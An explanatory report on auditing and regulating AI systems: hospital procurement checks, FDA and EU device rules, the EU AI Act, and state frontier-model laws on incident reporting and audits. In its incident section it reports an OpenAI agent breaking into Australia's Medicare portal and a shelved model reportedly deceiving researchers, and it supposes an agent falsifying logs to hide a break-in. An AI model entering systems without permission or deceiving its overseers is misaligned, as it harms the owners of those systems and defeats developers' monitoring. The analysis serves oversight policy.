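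Training more evaluators will not be enough if they cannot run their own tests. Adan and colleagues studied 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. They found that evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computing power, funding and model access it required were at most partly independent. Kenya's institute, for example, progressed from labelling data to designing tasks in the joint exercises, but there is no record of it running the models itself.

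### Secrets and stale findings

A developer has good reasons to guard its secrets. The theft of METR's access key shows that criminals target assessors too, and an auditor with several clients might leak one company's methods to another. Companies that plan to merge face a similar problem and often solve it with "clean teams", who read the other side's confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could also work on the developer's premises or use its monitored laptops. Anthropic and AISI have taken part in trials of a more technical solution, in which protected hardware hides the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer. So far, those trials have involved only small systems not in commercial use.

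Companies can reasonably control access to confidential information, but confidentiality is a poor reason to refuse an audit. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw negative conclusions when a company withholds information without a good reason, as financial auditors can. The company's board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary the auditor had confirmed was fair.

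Frequent model releases make audits harder to keep up to date. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a three-month audit of the earlier model that began on its release day would have ended after the later model went on sale.

Auditing the whole company helps findings stay valid for longer, because some parts of a company change more slowly than its models. One proposal is to examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, review each major release or incident when it happens, and use software to monitor the product continuously. For example, a finding that research agents had unrestricted internet access would remain useful until the company closed the connection, even if it changed models. Each audit would also list the conditions under which its findings hold, and the certification would lapse or go under review if one of them changed. Nobody has yet agreed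 how large a change should have to be to trigger this. If the threshold is too low, auditors will spend their time on trivial updates, and if it is too high, a company could keep its certification after a dangerous change.

### What a hospital would still need to check

Even an up-to-date audit of a developer would answer only some of a hospital's questions. Brundage and colleagues' proposal excludes companies that only use someone else's model, and they say high-risk uses need separate assessments. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, purpose, users and working conditions that the assessor examined. The same model might draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another, and perhaps only the second use needs an independent assessment.

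| Question from a hospital buying an AI scribe | Could an audit of the model's developer answer it? | How the hospital could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer follow its own release rules? | Yes, from AAL-2 | It would have to rely on the audit |
| Does the developer protect its models and data from theft? | Partly, with more certainty at higher levels | It would have to rely on the audit |
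| Does the scribe record the right drug when our patients and doctors speak? | No | Compare notes with recordings of consultations |
| Which patient records can the scribe open or change? | No | Check its permissions |
| Do our doctors notice its mistakes? | No | Plant errors in practice notes and count how many they catch |

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a way to assess a particular AI system where an organisation uses it. They call it assurance because they associate audits with finding faults after launch, whereas their method is meant to help an organisation improve a system at every stage. The assessor first uses a chart to establish who is responsible for what, then interviews everyone involved, from managers and developers to users and the people the system affects. The assessor also examines the data, models and test results, uses a scoring guide to compare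 all this with good practice, and writes a standard report on what to improve.

The researchers tried the method on software that labels business documents at a large private company and on a tool that helps a government agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They found early evidence that the method was usable in both organisations and could identify problems specific to each system. They also learned that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

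This is a promising start, but the researchers were testing their own method, and the six experts gave opinions on it rather than carrying out assessments. The study also did not test whether organisations that score well later have fewer harmful failures. Testing this would require following many systems over several years, ideally with different assessors examining the same system to see whether they agree.

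A hospital that used this method would still depend on the developer for some of the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues point out that organisations adopting AI rarely get the inside information they need to assess it in their own setting. A hospital could ask for some of this information in its contract, including a list of what the developer's auditor did not examine and prompt notice of any change that invalidates the audit.

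## What the law requires before and after deployment

A hospital can ask for those terms in a contract, but the seller can refuse. A law can require every developer in a market to submit its product for checking, or at least to report what went wrong. As of December 2026, medical device laws are the main ones that require an outside check of an AI system before use.

| System | Must an outsider check it before use? |
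|---|---|
| Medical device software in the United States | Usually, by the FDA, unless the device is low-risk |
| US software that only supports a clinician's decision, or promotes general wellness | No, if it meets the FDA's criteria |
| Software used for diagnosis or treatment in the EU | Yes, by an outside body |
| Other high-risk uses in the EU, such as hiring or credit scoring | Mostly no; from December 2027 developers assess themselves |
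| Frontier models under California, New York and Illinois law | No; Illinois requires a yearly audit from 2028 |
| Frontier models under US federal policy | No; government testing is voluntary |

### When the FDA reviews clinical software

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker of a medium- or high-risk device usually has to send the FDA evidence before selling it. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. The FDA gains nothing from the sale and can demand more data, so its review is much closer to an independent assessment than Ontario's attestations were. But the reviewers mostly read the maker's own results and don't usually run the software themselves.

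In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device. Two law firms' summaries, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), describe the test, which has four criteria. Software is exempt only if it meets all of them:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
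- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision or gives her recommendations.
- She can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A company doesn't need FDA review to sell a program that reads a patient's chart and suggests an antibiotic to the doctor, along with the guideline and the facts behind the suggestion. A program that looks for pneumonia on a chest X-ray is a device. A version of the antibiotic program that advises the patient directly is generally a device too, because the exemption covers advice to professionals, as CITI Program explains. Doctronic's renewal service therefore has no obvious claim to this exemption, and Utah could not waive federal law. A sepsis score is harder to classify, but a tool that shows only a number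 from 0 to 100 would probably fail the last criterion, because a doctor can't review the basis for the number.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these criteria. The January 6 version replaced one from 2022. Critics of the earlier version, including a senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, had complained that the FDA was imposing conditions Congress had not written. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, the FDA will now use "enforcement discretion" if only that recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This means the FDA may still consider the software a device but does not plan to enforce the device rules against its maker. The agency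 could reverse that policy without a new law.

On the same day, the FDA relaxed its policy on wellness products. It will not focus its oversight on those that measure blood glucose, blood pressure or oxygen saturation if they meet certain criteria. The agency made both changes without asking for public comment, according to National Law Review. A day later, it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. Chen (2026) reports in *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software* that a revised version of the decision-support guidance replaced the January 6 text on January 29. Most summaries by lawyers describe the earlier text, so a company near the boundary should check the later one.

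The critics of the 2022 guidance had a fair point, since an agency should not regulate what Congress has exempted. But the exemption itself is weak because it depends on whether a doctor *could* review the basis for a recommendation, and a busy doctor may not do so. Ontario's defence of its AI scribes also relied on doctors to do the reviewing. A single recommendation is also easier to accept without thinking than a list of three, although nobody has shown how much difference this makes for the products now outside review.

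### The same software in Europe

The EU has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa at least. It is in Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. For all three classes, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an outside organisation authorised by a national government to assess products. The antibiotic program that an American company can sell without review would therefore need an outside check in Germany or France.

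Notified bodies examine the maker's technical documents and quality management system. They return at least once a year after the product goes on sale, and they must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, which raises the familiar worry that auditors will be lenient with their clients. But a maker may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier applications that it withdrew or that another body refused. These rules make it much harder for a maker to try several assessors in private and publish only the most favorable result.

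Makers can still avoid the check by choosing what purpose they claim for their software, as British scribe companies can. Class I software needs no certificate, and a program that its maker offers only for general information may not count as a medical device.

### The EU AI Act's conformity assessment

Outside medicine, the EU AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, whose developers must complete a conformity assessment before they sell them. It is a common belief that this always means an outside assessment. Article 43 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires one only for some systems:

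| High-risk system | Who assesses it | New rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as facial recognition, where the developer fully follows official EU standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometrics, where it does not or no such standards exist | A notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice | The developer | December 2, 2027 |
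| AI in medical devices of Class IIa or above | A notified body, as part of the device assessment | August 2, 2028 |

The AI Act lets developers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas it lists as high-risk. One of the seven, "essential services", includes systems for triaging emergency patients. If such a system is also a medical device, the device rules will usually require a notified body to assess it, but the AI Act alone would not.

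A developer that assesses itself must check its quality management system, compare its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirm that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product match those documents. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. This process is better than Ontario's form of attestation because the developer must have the documents, and regulators can demand them for ten years after the product goes on sale. But a buyer who sees the mark on recruitment software can't infer that anyone outside the company has tested it.

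EU lawmakers explained in the Act's preamble that they limited outside assessment, at least at first, because product certifiers had little experience with these uses of AI. That concern was reasonable, given how few people can audit AI. The European Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to the eight listed areas on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in a regulation that took effect on July 27 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Leaseurope's *New application dates* gives both new dates. The amendments also prohibit more uses of AI and give the EU's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new prohibitions took effect on December 2, 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.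 For that reason, National Law Review warns companies not to treat the amendments as a broad pause.

The delay also gives developers a reason to launch early. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems eventually have to comply anyway. A company that starts selling recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore avoid the assessment that a competitor launching a month later would need.

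The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must evaluate them and report serious incidents, but don't need an outsider's approval to release them.

### Three state laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier-model laws with much of the same wording. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York added these thresholds in an amendment that aligned its law with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

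The laws address "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. An AI scribe that records the wrong drug and a coding agent that erases a small company's database both fall far outside this definition.

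The details in this table come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
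| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief that one occurred | 72 hours from learning enough for a reasonable belief that one occurred |
| Deadline if it threatens imminent death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
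| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Outside check before release | None | None | None |

Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, protects its models from theft and manages risks from models it uses only internally. It must also cover the use of outsiders to assess risks, but the laws set no minimum. When the company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though it may lawfully report that they were not involved at all.

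A developer breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But this can discourage ambitious promises. A developer that promises an outside test before every release and skips one could owe up to $1 million, while a developer that never promised outside tests would owe nothing for running none. Developers can also change their frameworks, as OpenAI did while applying its own to GPT-6 Astra, as long as they publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

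In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that California has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and has to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 53, as saying that it "does a little, not enough". That seems a fair description. The law protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that lies about its testing takes a real legal risk, but the state can act only after someone notices the lie.

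The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The reputational damage from a state attorney general's lawsuit could hurt a company more than the fine.

### What Illinois auditors will check

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Each large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must be able to see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises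 and take no copies.

The auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied" with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must explain the redactions as far as it can without revealing what they protect.

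Illinois's audit requirement improves on California's law because a company can no longer be the only judge of whether it followed its framework. But the auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is strict enough or whether a particular model is safe, so a company whose framework promises little could pass easily.

The law requires a developer to hire an auditor each year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a first report could appear as late as 2029. A company might release several models between audits. The law also does not require a company to disclose that it dismissed an auditor before the report was ready, whereas a European device maker must disclose a withdrawn application. An amendment could fix this by requiring each company to announce its auditor's name when the audit begins.

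### Would the Medicare break-in have been reportable?

OpenAI's agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on June 19, 2026. OpenAI had documented the break-in by August 12 and emailed Services Australia on September 10. Only California's law was in force at the time, and it almost certainly did not require a report.

OpenAI easily passes the revenue test. It has not published how much computing power it used to train the experimental model, but the total was probably more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must report critical safety incidents involving any of its frontier models, released or not, so an internal model is not exempt. California's official form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

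The difficulty is the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four branches:

| Branch of the definition | Did the portal incident meet it? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, causing death or injury | No. The agent entered someone else's system, and nobody took the model |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No. The conduct resembles an unsupervised cyberattack, but the harm was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
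| Loss of control of the model, causing death or injury | No. OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| The model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Not on the published facts. The agent got past Services Australia's defences, and OpenAI has not reported that it deceived OpenAI |

The last branch excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. That exclusion would not have applied to OpenAI's agent, which was answering a question about spending on skin medicines. But the branch also requires deception, and there is no published evidence of that.

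The result would be the same under the New York and Illinois laws, which use the same definition. New York's law might not cover the model at all, because it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* contrasts this with California's law, which has no such express limit.

Now change one fact. Suppose the agent had also falsified OpenAI's logs to hide the break-in, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The last branch would then apply. If OpenAI understood all this on August 12, and the two later laws had already been in force and covered the model, these deadlines would have followed:

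| Rule | Report due by |
|---|---|
| California, 15 days | August 27 |
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | August 15 |
| Any of the three, if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury (24 hours) | August 13 |

OpenAI emailed Services Australia 14 days after the California reporting deadline and 26 days after the other states' deadline. But even a report filed on time in California would have gone to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the portal's owner. None of the three laws requires a developer to notify the victim of an attack by its model. California may share reports with the federal government and state agencies, but its law does not list foreign governments as recipients. The public would have learned little, because the reports are exempt from public records requests and the state publishes only anonymous, combined figures once a year.

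The deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly could in practice have longer to report than one that monitors them closely.

GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved in September, may have come closer to the definition because it reportedly tried to deceive researchers. Whether California's rule applied depends on unpublished details, such as whether the model was trying to get around OpenAI's monitoring and whether the tests were meant to provoke deception. If OpenAI filed a report, the public would have no right to see it.

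There is a case for a high reporting threshold, because a state office that received a report of every unexpected action by an agent might overlook the serious ones. Legislators could instead require a report whenever a model enters someone else's computer system without permission, and require the developer to tell the system's owner first. That rule would have covered the Medicare portal but not every odd visit to a public website.

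### Federal testing before release

The US government has a voluntary arrangement for testing frontier models before release. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 told agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

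An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Thirty days would be ample for a test like the UK AI Security Institute's four-day trial of GPT-6.2 Astra, but tight for even the lowest level of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose. The order also states that it gives no power to require a licence or advance clearance for a model, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes, so the government can't use it to block a release, however badly the model performs in testing.

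The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not publish the document, the measures it would use or the date when testing would start (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. A hospital or bank can't tell from the announcement which models the government has tested or what a good result would mean.

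In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu makes the related criticism that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, such as one that MITRE runs, because they don't depend on developers' money and already have secure buildings. The agencies would still make the final decision. Involving the centres would take longer, but it would add a technical check without giving secrets to a commercial auditor.

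The independence of the government's own testers is also in question. The federal centre that tests AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, belongs to the Commerce Department. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Closer contact might help the centre's warnings reach people who can act on them. But the White House also wants American AI companies to stay ahead, and testers may find it harder to deliver bad news to an office with that goal.

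*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. No state law in force or due to start in 2027 gives officials the power to block a release. The draft would also override state AI laws, so Illinois's audit requirement could end before the first audit takes place unless Congress includes a similar requirement in the federal law.
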